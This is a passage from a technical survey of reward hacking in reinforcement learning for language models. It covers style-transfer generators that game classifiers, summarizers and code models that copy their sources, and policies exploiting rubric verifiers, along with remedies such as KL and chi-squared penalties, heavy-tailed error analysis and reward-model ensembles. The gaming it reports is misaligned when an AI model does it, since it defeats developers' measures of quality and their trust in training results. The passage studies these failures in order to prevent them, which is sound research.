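| System | Accuracy (%) | Perplexity | BLEU with source | Similarity to source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle loss, before reward training | 91.7 | 392 | 51.2 | 76.2 |
| Similarity reward, no fluency reward | 92.1 | 348 | 51.4 | 79.8 |
| Similarity reward | 94.2 | 292 | 52.6 | 81.6 |
| BLEU reward | 91.3 | 315 | 59.4 | 81.8 |

The model trained on BLEU kept content about as well as the one trained on similarity, scoring seven points higher on BLEU and practically the same on similarity. But it had lower accuracy and higher perplexity, and Liu and colleagues also report that its training was unstable. They suggest that the similarity reward leaves the generator more freedom because it puts less pressure on it to copy word sequences.

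They don't report how many outputs had a word added to the front, so we don't know how much changing the anchor affected gaming. The change wasn't enough to prevent it, since the Yelp model that gamed its classifier most obviously was trained with the similarity reward.

### When copying is the safest answer

If the anchor is too strong relative to the style term, the generator stops rewriting. The usual content measure can make this look like success. On Yelp, copying the source beats every system on BLEU with human rewrites (22.5), and only its 4.1% accuracy gives it away. (Dai and colleagues measured nearly the same values, 23 and 3.8%. The 2020 survey's figure of about 40 for copying on Yelp may come from different reference rewrites or another version of BLEU.)

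Copying also had the highest BLEU score on Amazon, at 40.0 against 30.1 for the best system. On the formality dataset, two systems scored higher than copying, at 44.1 and 46.3 against 41.5.

A combined score solves part of this problem by penalizing outputs that leave the style unchanged. Sancheti and colleagues multiply BLEU by accuracy and divide by their sum, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. On the Yelp figures, copying the input scores 0.035 and Liu and colleagues' final model scores 0.170. But the model that put "great" in front of its sentences also scores 0.170, even though it made only a minimal change to the style.

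The summarizers that Ziegler and colleagues trained in 2019 had no explicit anchor, but the instructions to raters had a somewhat similar effect. The researchers told raters to penalize inaccuracy and redundancy, and didn't mention copying. They called the resulting policies "smart copiers" because the policies varied which sentences they copied from the source. On Reddit, for instance, the summary began with the post's first three words in 28.3% of cases overall, but in only 0.2% when the post opened with a greeting or filler such as "hi" or "okay".

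Copying from the source text was a safe way to keep summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries per system on each dataset and counted those that made only statements supported by the source.

| System | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before any fine-tuning | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised training | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Supervised training, then human feedback | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
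| Human feedback only (the copiers) | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

The systems that paraphrased often swapped names or merged sentences wrongly. Ziegler and colleagues suppose that the original model sometimes copied, was accurate when it did, and so learned to copy more. That explains the policy's behavior, but not why raters preferred copied text to summaries written by people. Raters even chose a fixed rule that copies the first three sentences over the trained policy in 55% of cases for Reddit and 60% for news.

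It's debatable whether this copying was a failure. A summary made of well-chosen sentences from the article is useful and usually true. Copying is a failure only if the designers wanted the policy to write its own sentences. Ziegler and colleagues did want that, but their reward had no term for it. In style transfer, by contrast, the style classifier gives a copy of the source text a low score.

The same failure occurs when the source text is a program. *Kevin* (2025) describes a language model trained to rewrite code from PyTorch, a machine learning library, as faster code for graphics processors. Early policies copied the original program or called it from inside their own. A copy always gives the right results, so when the model's real attempts failed, copies were probably the only answers that earned a reward. The researchers switched to a stronger starting model, but it rewrote only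 the simple operations and left the computationally demanding ones in PyTorch. They then gave zero reward to any answer that still used PyTorch's own operations. This is in effect a style requirement, checked by a rule that is harder to game than a classifier.

### Translation still has a source

Translation is the task in current reinforcement learning most similar to style transfer, because every output must keep the meaning of a source text. Translation researchers have reused several of the anchors above. *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies cycle consistency. The model translates a sentence, translates it back, and is rewarded for the overlap in short character sequences between the result and the original. On its own, this reward would presumably also be high if the model left the sentence in its original language. *Mending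 the Holes* (2026), which trains on source sentences without human translations, guards against this by checking the output's language. It also adds a score for how well the words of the two sentences correspond, because a learned estimate of translation quality proved possible to game when used alone.

*Translation with Thought* (2026) reports that when a learned semantic measure was the only quality reward, the reward stayed high while BLEU fell rapidly, as the policy wrote vague paraphrases or copied words from the source. Adding BLEU to the reward kept the two measures from diverging in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because both measures were then part of the reward and could be expected to rise.

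BLEU was the problem in 2020 and the solution in 2026 because the comparison text was different. Liu and colleagues compared the output with the source, which has the wrong style, so a perfect score meant the style transfer had failed. A translation system compares its output with a human translation, where a perfect score is the desired result.

### Reference answers in place of a source

Most prompts to a language model contain no text to preserve, but the prompt can serve as a loose anchor. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) has a model read only the response and infer the instruction that most plausibly led to it. This is similar to the round trip in style transfer, but goes in only one direction. If the inferred instruction resembles the real one, the response is at least on topic. The resemblance is little evidence that the response is correct, and a response that merely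 repeated the question would make the instruction very easy to infer.

A reference answer is a much tighter anchor. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether BLEU against such answers could replace a reward model. They first compared it with human choices between pairs of chatbot responses. With five reference answers written by language models, BLEU matched the human choice 74.2% of the time, compared with roughly 76% to 78% for two strong reward models and 65.1% for always picking the longer response.

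Agreement depended heavily on the quality of the references. It was above 72% with a single reference from a strong model, but 60.9% with one from a model of half a billion parameters, which was worse than judging by length. References much longer than the responses also reduced agreement, probably because the many unmatched words obscure the difference between the two responses. BLEU did poorly on mathematics, where correct answers can be written in quite different ways.

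Chang and colleagues then trained three models on 5,000 prompts, using either BLEU or a reward model as the reward. The table gives average scores on four tests of instruction following.

| Starting model | Before training | Imitating the references | BLEU reward | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 34.3 | 40.0 | 44.6 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 30.1 | 32.2 | 33.8 | 36.2 |
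| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 29.1 | 33.2 | 32.2 | 31.6 |

Training with BLEU as the reward worked nearly as well as training with the reward model for two of the language models. For Llama, BLEU did slightly better than the reward model, but plain imitation did better than both. Human raters found the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained outputs about equally good, and the BLEU-trained models made more statements supported by evidence.

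These results are surprising because in summarization experiments in 2020, optimizing ROUGE, another measure of word overlap, soon stopped helping. The policy can't copy a reference it never sees, and if it reproduced the reference anyway, it would have done the task. But training lasted only one pass over the prompts, and most of them were writing tasks, which the researchers chose because BLEU agreed well with reward models there. With longer training, the policy might learn to match phrases in the reference without answering the question.

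### Rubrics, and how policies game them

For open-ended questions with many good answers, researchers now often use a rubric, a list of criteria written for one prompt. A language model acting as verifier reads the response and marks each criterion as met or not. If criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$ and the mark $g_k$ is 1 or 0, the reward is

$$R(x,y)=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,g_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

A rubric anchors the output by listing the content a response should contain. The policy can game it by exploiting the verifier's mistakes or what the list leaves out.

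In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, with either a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the verifier newly marked as satisfied and calculated the share, by weight, that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected.

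| Verifier | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Before training, the weak verifier wrongly approved only about a tenth of all medical criteria. By the end of training, most of the new credit it gave was undeserved. On a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with it peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

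Both verifiers made similar kinds of errors. In 36% of cases, the response met only some of a criterion's several requirements. In about 35%, the verifier credited something the response had only implied or had omitted, and in the rest it accepted a related claim or the right general topic. *MetaRubric* (2026) tests for undeserved credit by deleting the passage that supposedly earned it and grading the response again, and sometimes the response still receives the credit.

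The better verifier didn't solve the second problem. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) summarizes the figures from the same experiments. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight was on criteria that require something to be present, such as a particular fact. The policy met more of these by writing longer answers with more claims, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that factual correctness, relevance and conciseness declined. The policy could meet a criterion that requires advice to see a doctor by adding a stock disclaimer at the end, which is about as easy as adding "great" at the beginning.

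A content anchor in style transfer limits both omissions and additions, because extra words lower BLEU and similarity scores, whereas a rubric made up mostly of required facts limits only omissions. Mahmoud and colleagues' evidence for this explanation is correlational, and the judges without a rubric may have their own biases, such as a preference for shorter answers.

Several groups have since changed how the rubric enters training. *Rubric Dropout* removes a random part of the rubric at every step so that the policy doesn't train on a fixed set of criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) groups the criteria into dimensions whose items must be met together, so a response can't make up for a missing element with easy points elsewhere. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair defects in the rubric before training. If the rubric omits a criterion, only repairing its content can help.

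### Where the remedy carries over

Anchoring to a source can also be used with reward models when the prompt contains a text whose content the response must keep, as in translation, summarization, editing and rewriting code. The reward still needs an opposing term that gives a low score to a copy of the source. This term is easy to write for translation, because a program can check the output's language. In summarization a length limit isn't enough, because a policy can meet it by copying a few sentences, as the smart copiers did. The designers therefore have to decide whether copied sentences are acceptable and reward the policy accordingly.

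For questions with a fairly settled answer, a good reference answer can anchor the output as a source text does, with the advantage that moving closer to it doesn't conflict with the task. The evidence so far comes from short training runs. Advice, argument and fiction have neither a source nor a single right answer. A rubric can list some of what a good response contains, but it is another imperfect scoring model, and a policy trained hard against it needs some further restraint.

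## Penalizing drift with a KL term

When a prompt contains no text to preserve, a KL penalty can still hold the policy close to the model it started from.

### The penalized reward

Ziegler and colleagues write $\rho$ for the reference policy and train on the modified reward

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}.$$

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* gives three purposes for the KL term. It acts as an entropy bonus, which encourages variety, and it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is valid. It is also part of the task definition in the paper's style tasks. Raters judged whether a continuation was positive or vividly descriptive, and the researchers relied on the KL term to keep it coherent and on topic. A style-transfer system would have used separate rewards for fluency and content to do this.

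The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward is subtracted per nat of KL divergence. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled the reward model to have a variance of 1 on the reference policy's outputs, so with $\beta=0.1$, the value they used for news summaries, ten nats subtract one standard deviation of reward. For Reddit summaries they used 0.03. Coefficients from papers that scale their rewards differently aren't comparable.

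Runs with the same coefficient and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments the researchers therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust the coefficient:

$$e_t=\operatorname{clip}\left(\frac{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_t\,\|\,\rho)-D_{\text{target}}}{D_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t).$$

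If the target is 10 nats and the policy is at 11, $\beta$ rises by 1%. At 12 nats or more it rises by 2%, the most the clipping allows, so $\beta$ takes 35 steps to double. The targets for the human-rated style tasks were 10 nats for sentiment and 6 for descriptiveness. Spread over a 24-token continuation, a divergence of 10 nats means the policy makes a typical token about 1.5 times as probable as the reference policy does.

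### Origins in music and dialogue

Ziegler and colleagues credit the constraint to two earlier papers with Jaques as first author. One of them, *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016), adapted it from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximizes reward while staying close to a prior policy.

The researchers first trained a network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note of a melody. Its melodies were dull and repetitive, and 63% of their notes belonged to an excessively repeated stretch. The researchers then wrote a reward from rules of music theory, such as staying in key. They knew the rules were an incomplete measure of a good melody, so they also penalized departure from the original network. All three versions of their method nearly eliminated the repetition, and listeners preferred the new melodies to the original network's.

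A fourth model, trained on the rules alone, drifted much further. The original network gave this model's notes a typical probability of about 1 in 38, the same as a random choice among the 38 options. Listeners didn't rate this model, so the study shows that rules and prior together beat the prior alone, but not how much the penalty improved the music.

The logarithm in the penalty splits into two parts:

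$$-\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}=\log\rho(y\mid x)-\log\pi(y\mid x).$$

The first part of the KL term rewards text that is probable under the reference policy, and the second rewards variety. One version of *Sequence Tutor* used only the first part, so its best policy always makes the same choice in the same situation. A style-transfer system that uses a language model's log-probability as its fluency reward also has the first part. For example, the 2020 system of Liu and colleagues had a fluency reward and an adversarial discriminator, but no explicit KL penalty.

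The second paper, *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019), applied the method to chatbots, partly for a different reason. Its bots learned from a fixed set of 14,232 exchanges and couldn't try out new replies during training. Their estimates for replies missing from the set were unreliable and tended to be too high, so the penalty kept the bots close to replies they had data about.

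The penalty also limited gaming. The reward combined signs that the user was enjoying the conversation, such as positive sentiment and laughter, with points for asking questions. Without the penalty, one bot asked a question at every turn, such as "where did you say to me?", and always used the maximum of 30 tokens. With the penalty, the bots wrote plausible sentences and became more polite and cheerful. Users rated each bot on five seven-point scales. The totals were 14.0 to 14.7 for the three bots with a KL penalty and 10.6 to 11.9 for three trained by other methods.

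This is good evidence that the penalty helped, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from correcting bad estimates and how much from limiting gaming. Users reacted more positively to the bots than to the model they started from, but didn't rate their quality any higher. Jaques and colleagues suspect that their rewards didn't cover everything that makes a good conversation.

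### The policy that the penalty aims for

The ideal policy under a KL penalty, as already noted, is the reference policy reweighted by the exponentiated reward. A short derivation shows why. For a fixed prompt, let

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\rho(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\rho(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\rho)+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this for the reward in the penalized objective, we get

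$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}\right]=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\right).$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are the same, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

Under this formula, a response that is $e$ times less probable than another needs $\beta$ more points of reward to match it. Three invented responses to one prompt illustrate this.

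| Response | Probability under $\rho$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.01 | 2 |
| Fluent exploit | 0.001 | 5 |
| Gibberish | 0.000001 | 8 |

The gibberish becomes more probable than the honest answer when $10^{-6}e^{8/\beta}>10^{-2}e^{2/\beta}$, that is, when

$$\beta<\frac{8-2}{\ln(10^{-2}/10^{-6})}\approx0.65.$$

For the fluent exploit, the same calculation gives $\beta<3/\ln 10\approx1.30$. The next table shows each response's share of the total probability that the ideal policy assigns to the three responses.

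| $\beta$ | Honest answer | Fluent exploit | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69% | 31% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 33% | 66% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 70% | 28% |
| 0.3 | 0.002% | 4% | 96% |

Raising $\beta$ from 0.3 to 1 would nearly eliminate the gibberish, but the fluent exploit would then be twice as common as the honest answer. As $\beta$ rises, the penalty stops improbable exploits before fluent ones, so readable output is weak evidence that a policy has stopped gaming its reward.

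In practice, training only approaches the ideal policy. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the ideal reward for a small GPT-2 trained against their sentiment classifier. After two million continuations, the number used in their main experiments, their policies still fell well short of it, but more training largely closed the gap. Sampling also gives some protection against rare exploits, since a pattern with a probability of one in a million would appear only about twice in two million samples from the reference policy. However, a policy can still reach such a pattern gradually through more probable variants.

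### Exploits that are probable from the start

The second experiment in *Sequence Tutor* found something close to the fluent exploit. Jaques and colleagues trained a network to write molecules as strings of characters, rewarding valid strings and properties useful in a drug. They noticed that the model could exploit the reward by repeating the one-letter molecule "N" or by writing long chains of carbon atoms, which got an unrealistically high score on one of the properties. They changed the reward to penalize strings that were shorter, or had longer runs of carbon, than any in the training data.

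With both the patches and the KL penalty, the share of valid molecules rose from 30.3% to 35.8%, and the average score doubled on the property that carbon chains had inflated. But a broader measure of drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417, because the model still tended to generate simple molecules with a lot of carbon. The researchers attribute this partly to simple strings being more likely to be valid, and partly to carbon being highly probable under the original network. A KL penalty only weakly discourages a shortcut that the original network already makes probable.

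The copied summaries of 2019 fit the same pattern. Copying became the dominant behavior even though training included a KL penalty throughout. The original language model already copied some of the time, so a policy could copy much more without producing text that was improbable under the reference policy.

In the translation experiment where ellipses multiplied, Pang and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.1. They note that a well-known paper on training an assistant used 0.001, though the two rewards may have had different scales. An ellipsis is ordinary punctuation, and adding one increases the KL term only slightly. In another translation run, even large coefficients didn't prevent repetition.

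Pang and colleagues give several reasons why staying close to a model trained on human text may not be enough. Such a model can give high probability to bad text, including translations that are far too short and repeated phrases. When good examples are scarce, as in style transfer, the reference policy may also be poor, and a better policy has to move away from it. The coefficient $\beta$ is also difficult to choose, because this requires some measure other than the proxy reward. The ideal policy's proxy reward only falls as $\beta$ rises, so tuning for proxy reward always favors a smaller penalty.

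### Folding a content anchor into the reference policy

A content anchor and a KL penalty look like separate restraints, but an objective that has both can be rewritten with only one. Suppose the reward includes an anchor $c\,s(x,y)$, where $s$ is the similarity between source and output and $c$ is its weight. Define a new reference policy that favors outputs close to the source:

$$\rho_s(y\mid x)=\frac{\rho(y\mid x)\,e^{c\,s(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_s(x)},$$

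where $Z_s(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Then

$$r+c\,s-\beta\log\frac{\pi}{\rho}=r-\beta\log\frac{\pi}{\rho_s}+\beta\log Z_s(x).$$

The last term depends on the source but not on the output, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. Training with an anchor and a KL penalty therefore has the same ideal policy as training with only a KL penalty toward $\rho_s$. Roth and colleagues already used a reference model similar to $\rho_s$, because their KL penalty measured drift from a paraphrasing model, which already favors text close in meaning to its input.

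The content anchor and the KL penalty can be compared on one scale. In the wedding-dress example from Yelp, the anchor gave the copy with "great" in front an advantage of 2.66 points over the proper rewrite. With $\beta=1$, this has the same effect as a reference policy that makes the copy 14 times as probable as the rewrite. A language model trained on ordinary sentences would instead favor the rewrite, because the copy is bad English. If it made the rewrite 100 times as probable as the copy (a guess, for illustration), the KL penalty would take 4.6 points off the copy's relative score, more than the anchor had added. A KL penalty might therefore have helped against the Yelp trick. It would probably have helped less against "game" on Amazon, where the reviews used to train the generator contain the word thousands of times.

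The equivalence is limited because the algebra can fold any function $s$ into the reference policy, including a second style classifier or a word count. A plain language model can assign a fluent change of topic the same probability as a faithful rewrite, and a KL term toward that model will penalize both equally. Only the anchor contains information about the source's meaning. The equivalence also requires $\beta$ to be greater than zero. Without an entropy term, an objective with an anchor has no such counterpart, and its best policy writes the highest-scoring output for each source.

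### The penalty compared with stopping early

The rising and falling curves that Gao and colleagues measured in 2022 come from reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. They tested the penalty in a separate experiment, with a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL divergence, the penalized policies had a higher proxy reward than the unpenalized one, but the same gold reward. The penalty only made the gold reward level off sooner, much as stopping training early would.

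The theory predicts the first half of this result. The ideal policy $\pi^*$ has the highest proxy reward of any policy at its KL divergence, so a penalty should help training get more proxy reward per nat. In this experiment, the extra proxy reward did not improve quality.

Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to training settings. Even without a KL penalty, PPO limits each update, which slows the policy's drift from its starting point. They don't know why this indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty. In 2026, Aouad and colleagues obtained similar fits for best-of-$n$ sampling and for an approximation to the ideal penalized policy, which also suggests that the form of optimization matters less than one might expect.

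Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) report results in *Correlated Proxies* that look much more favorable to the penalty. They used a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy, and trained five policies with each method. The table gives the median true reward and the standard deviation across the five runs. The chi-squared penalty is their proposed alternative.

| Policy | True reward |
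|---|---|
| Starting policy | 16.37 |
| Trained without a penalty | 9.16 ± 0.80 |
| Trained with a KL penalty | 16.81 ± 0.27 |
| Trained with a chi-squared penalty | 16.94 ± 0.07 |

The KL penalty prevented a loss of about 7 points and allowed a gain of less than half a point. This is consistent with the 2022 result, because the unpenalized policies apparently trained to the end of the run and might have been better than the starting policy if stopped earlier.

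Early stopping and the KL penalty both require some measure of true quality, to choose when to stop or to set $\beta$. Laidlaw and colleagues report the coefficient that worked best by the true reward, which a developer normally can't observe. The penalty's practical advantage is that training settles near one policy, so the exact stopping time matters less.

### Rare outputs with enormous rewards

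A small KL divergence doesn't always mean that a policy is safe from errors in the reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is true quality and $X$ is error. They show that the result of optimization depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. The distribution of $X$ is heavy-tailed if its upper tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

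$$\lim_{t\to\infty}e^{at}\,P(X>t)=\infty\quad\text{for every }a>0.$$

If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. The proof constructs them by moving a little probability onto extremely overrated outputs.

For example, suppose the reference policy writes outputs with a reward above $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$. For $t=10{,}000$, that is one output in a trillion. A new policy writes such outputs one time in a thousand and otherwise behaves as before. Its average reward is higher by about 10 or more, at a cost of roughly

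$$0.001\,\ln\frac{0.001}{10^{-12}}\approx0.02\text{ nats}.$$

Since 99.9% of its outputs haven't changed, the policy is hardly any better than before. If the tail were exponential, with $P(U>t)=e^{-t}$, the same change would produce a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. But they also prove that if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the ideal policy's true quality grows without limit as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero.

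To find out which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a chat model roughly followed a normal distribution, which is light-tailed. It was less clear whether its scores for strings of random tokens were light-tailed. They also used an attack algorithm to search for strings with very high rewards. The best string they found was so improbable that using it for 1% of responses would add about 13 nats of KL divergence while raising the average reward by less than 0.03.

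These results make catastrophic Goodhart look unlikely for the two models, but the search covered only a tiny fraction of the possible strings. Both models are also much smaller than the 70-billion-parameter reward model in the 2026 study by Aouad and colleagues, so the finding may not apply to current models.

Light tails leave a puzzle, because if errors were also independent of quality, the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured shouldn't occur. Kwa and colleagues think that independence is the assumption that fails. They give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of quality. Quality $V$ has a standard normal distribution. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when $V$ is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. As selection for a high proxy reward gets stricter, the selected outputs are increasingly mediocre ones with lucky errors, and the average quality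 approaches a fixed limit. (The paper gives this limit as 0. It should be 1, because the better outputs in the mediocre range need less luck.)

Setting a target for the KL divergence, as Ziegler and colleagues' controller does, may increase the risk when errors are heavy-tailed. A policy that has reached the target can still raise its reward by making its rare exploits more extreme, or by giving up some quality to use more of the allowed divergence on exploits. Kwa and colleagues consider it likely that quality would end up near its starting level, though they base this on a toy model, not an experiment.

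A reward with an upper limit prevents the catastrophic case. The usual style-transfer reward, $\log c(y)$, can't exceed zero because it is the logarithm of a probability, so no single rewrite can score high enough to make up for being extremely rare. The limit doesn't prevent ordinary gaming, since the generator that put "great" in front of its sentences succeeded with merely good scores on most of its outputs. Capping a reward can also distort the task. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading program, which would have no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses if its reward were capped.

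### Other ways to measure drift

Laidlaw and colleagues propose replacing the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\rho)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}-1\right].$$

The $\chi^2$ divergence uses the ratio of the two probabilities, whereas KL divergence uses the logarithm of that ratio, so $\chi^2$ grows much faster for improbable text. In the example with three responses, a policy that always wrote the fluent exploit would have a KL divergence of 6.9 nats, and one that always wrote the gibberish would have 13.8. Their penalty uses the square root of $\chi^2$, which is 32 for the first policy and 1,000 for the second.

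The chi-squared penalty comes with a guarantee. Let $\kappa$ be the correlation between proxy and true reward over the reference policy's outputs. Let $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ be the gains in the two rewards, each in standard deviations. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{true}}\ge\frac{1}{\kappa}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}}-\sqrt{(1-\kappa^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The bound requires only that the proxy be positively correlated with the true reward on ordinary outputs. Because it makes no assumption about how wrong the proxy is elsewhere, it soon stops guaranteeing improvement as the policy moves away from the reference policy. For example, with a correlation of 0.8 and a normally distributed proxy reward, a policy that writes only the top fifth of the reference policy's outputs by proxy reward has $\chi^2=4$ and a proxy gain of 1.40, so its true gain is at least 0.25. For the top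 tenth, $\chi^2$ is 9 and the proxy gain is 1.75, which puts the bound just below zero. The true gain may still be large, but the bound no longer guarantees that it is positive.

In the RLHF experiment, the chi-squared penalty beat the KL penalty by 0.13 points, which is less than the spread between KL runs. The chi-squared results varied less from run to run, but five runs are too few to show that the chi-squared penalty is better on average.

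The researchers' other proposal matters more for systems that act over many steps. The usual KL penalty compares the probabilities of actions, but small differences in action can add up to very different situations. Their example is a simulated insulin pump whose proxy reward gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step takes actions close to the reference policy's, but the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

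Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalize differences in the occupancy measure, which describes how often a policy reaches each situation and what it does there. In the insulin task, the best KL penalty on actions gave a true reward of −73.4 (in thousands), slightly worse than the starting policy's −72.6. The chi-squared penalty on occupancy raised it to −47.6, not far from the −43.4 of a policy trained on the true reward.

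For a language model that writes a single response to each prompt, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ when developers train models over long conversations or with tools. No formula gives the occupancy divergence directly, so they estimate it by training a discriminator, a kind of model also used in style transfer, to distinguish the situations the policy reaches from those the reference policy reaches.

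## Using several scoring models, in training and in evaluation

A KL penalty limits how far a policy can exploit a scoring model's errors but does not correct them. Adding more scoring models can cancel out some of these errors only if the models make different mistakes.

### More qualities, more roles or more opinions

Most style transfer systems already use several scoring models, one for each quality. Liu and colleagues, for example, add up separate rewards for style, content and fluency. But only one model scores style, so when it is wrong, there is no other style score to check it against.

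Other systems use two models of the same attribute for different jobs. *Complementary Auxiliary Classifiers for Label-Conditional Text Generation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) builds on a system in which an encoder turns a sentence into a latent code, and a decoder writes a sentence from the code and a label such as "positive". The system trains a classifier to predict the label from the code and trains the encoder to make the classifier fail, so that the code holds the content without the sentiment.

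This doesn't force the generator to use the label. If the training data consists of "The pizza tasted good" and "The sushi tasted bad", the generator can reproduce both sentences by learning that pizza is good and sushi is bad. Li and colleagues therefore added a classifier that reads the finished sentence and checks it for the requested label. On Yelp, their system reached 91.7% accuracy and a BLEU score of 43.6 with the source, compared with 61.3% and 28.6 for a single-generator version of the older system.

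Only one of the two classifiers scores any given sentence, so one classifier's score can't be used to check the other's. Giving that score too much weight leads to outputs such as "I like like like", so the researchers increased the weight gradually during training.

An ensemble is a set of models that score the same quality, with a rule that combines their scores into one reward. The closest thing to an ensemble in style transfer is the system in *Unsupervised Evaluation Metrics and Learning Criteria for Non-Parallel Textual Transfer* (Pang and Gimpel, 2018). The system has an adversarial discriminator for each style, and Pang and Gimpel added a second pair to prevent mode collapse, in which a generator keeps producing much the same output. The original pair processes sequences of three to five words, and the second pair processes sequences of one to three.

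On Yelp, the second pair raised average similarity to the source from 0.77 to 0.82 at nearly the same accuracy, but worsened perplexity from 36.4 to 43.3. The training objective sums both pairs' losses, so a generator can offset a bad score from one pair with a good score from the other. None of the style transfer systems described so far trains several style classifiers and lowers the reward when they disagree.

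### Rules for combining the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways to combine the scores of $k$ reward models $r_1,\dots,r_k$. One is the mean, $\bar r=\frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i$. Another, worst-case optimization, uses the lowest score, $\min_i r_i$. The remaining rule, uncertainty-weighted optimization, subtracts a multiple of the variance among the scores:

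$$r_{\text{UWO}}(x,y)=\bar r(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(r_i(x,y)-\bar r(x,y)\right)^2.$$

The following table applies the rules to invented scores from three reward models, with $\lambda=0.5$.

| Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 2.0, 1.9, 2.1 | 2.00 | 1.9 | 2.00 |
| Exploit of one model | 6.0, 0.5, 0.4 | 2.30 | 0.4 | −1.12 |
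| Exploit shared by all models | 5.0, 4.8, 5.1 | 4.97 | 4.8 | 4.96 |
| Better answer that one model underrates | 4.0, 4.2, 0.9 | 3.03 | 0.9 | 1.89 |

The exploit that targets one model beats the honest answer under the mean, because its single score of 6.0 outweighs its two low ones. It loses under the minimum, and under the variance rule when $\lambda$ is above about 0.04. The shared exploit wins under every rule. The models give it nearly equal scores, so the variance rule barely penalizes it.

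The last row shows a drawback of both conservative rules, which rank this answer below the honest one even though two of the three models score it much higher. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, also tried the median, which gives 2.0, 0.5, 5.0 and 4.0 for the four rows. With three models, the median discards one outlier in either direction but fails when two models share an error.

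All rules except the mean require the models' scores to be on a common scale, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee. A reward model can add any constant to all its scores for a prompt without changing its preference loss. Suppose one model scores two responses 0 and 1, and another scores them 10 and 11. They express the same preference, but the minimum always comes from the first model, and the second has no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues fix this by adding a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero:

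$$L_{\text{reg}}(\phi)=L(\phi)+\eta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(r_\phi(x,y_w)+r_\phi(x,y_l)\right)^2\right].$$

The weight $\lambda$ also depends on the scale. If every reward doubles, the mean doubles but the variance quadruples.

### Five reward models in place of one

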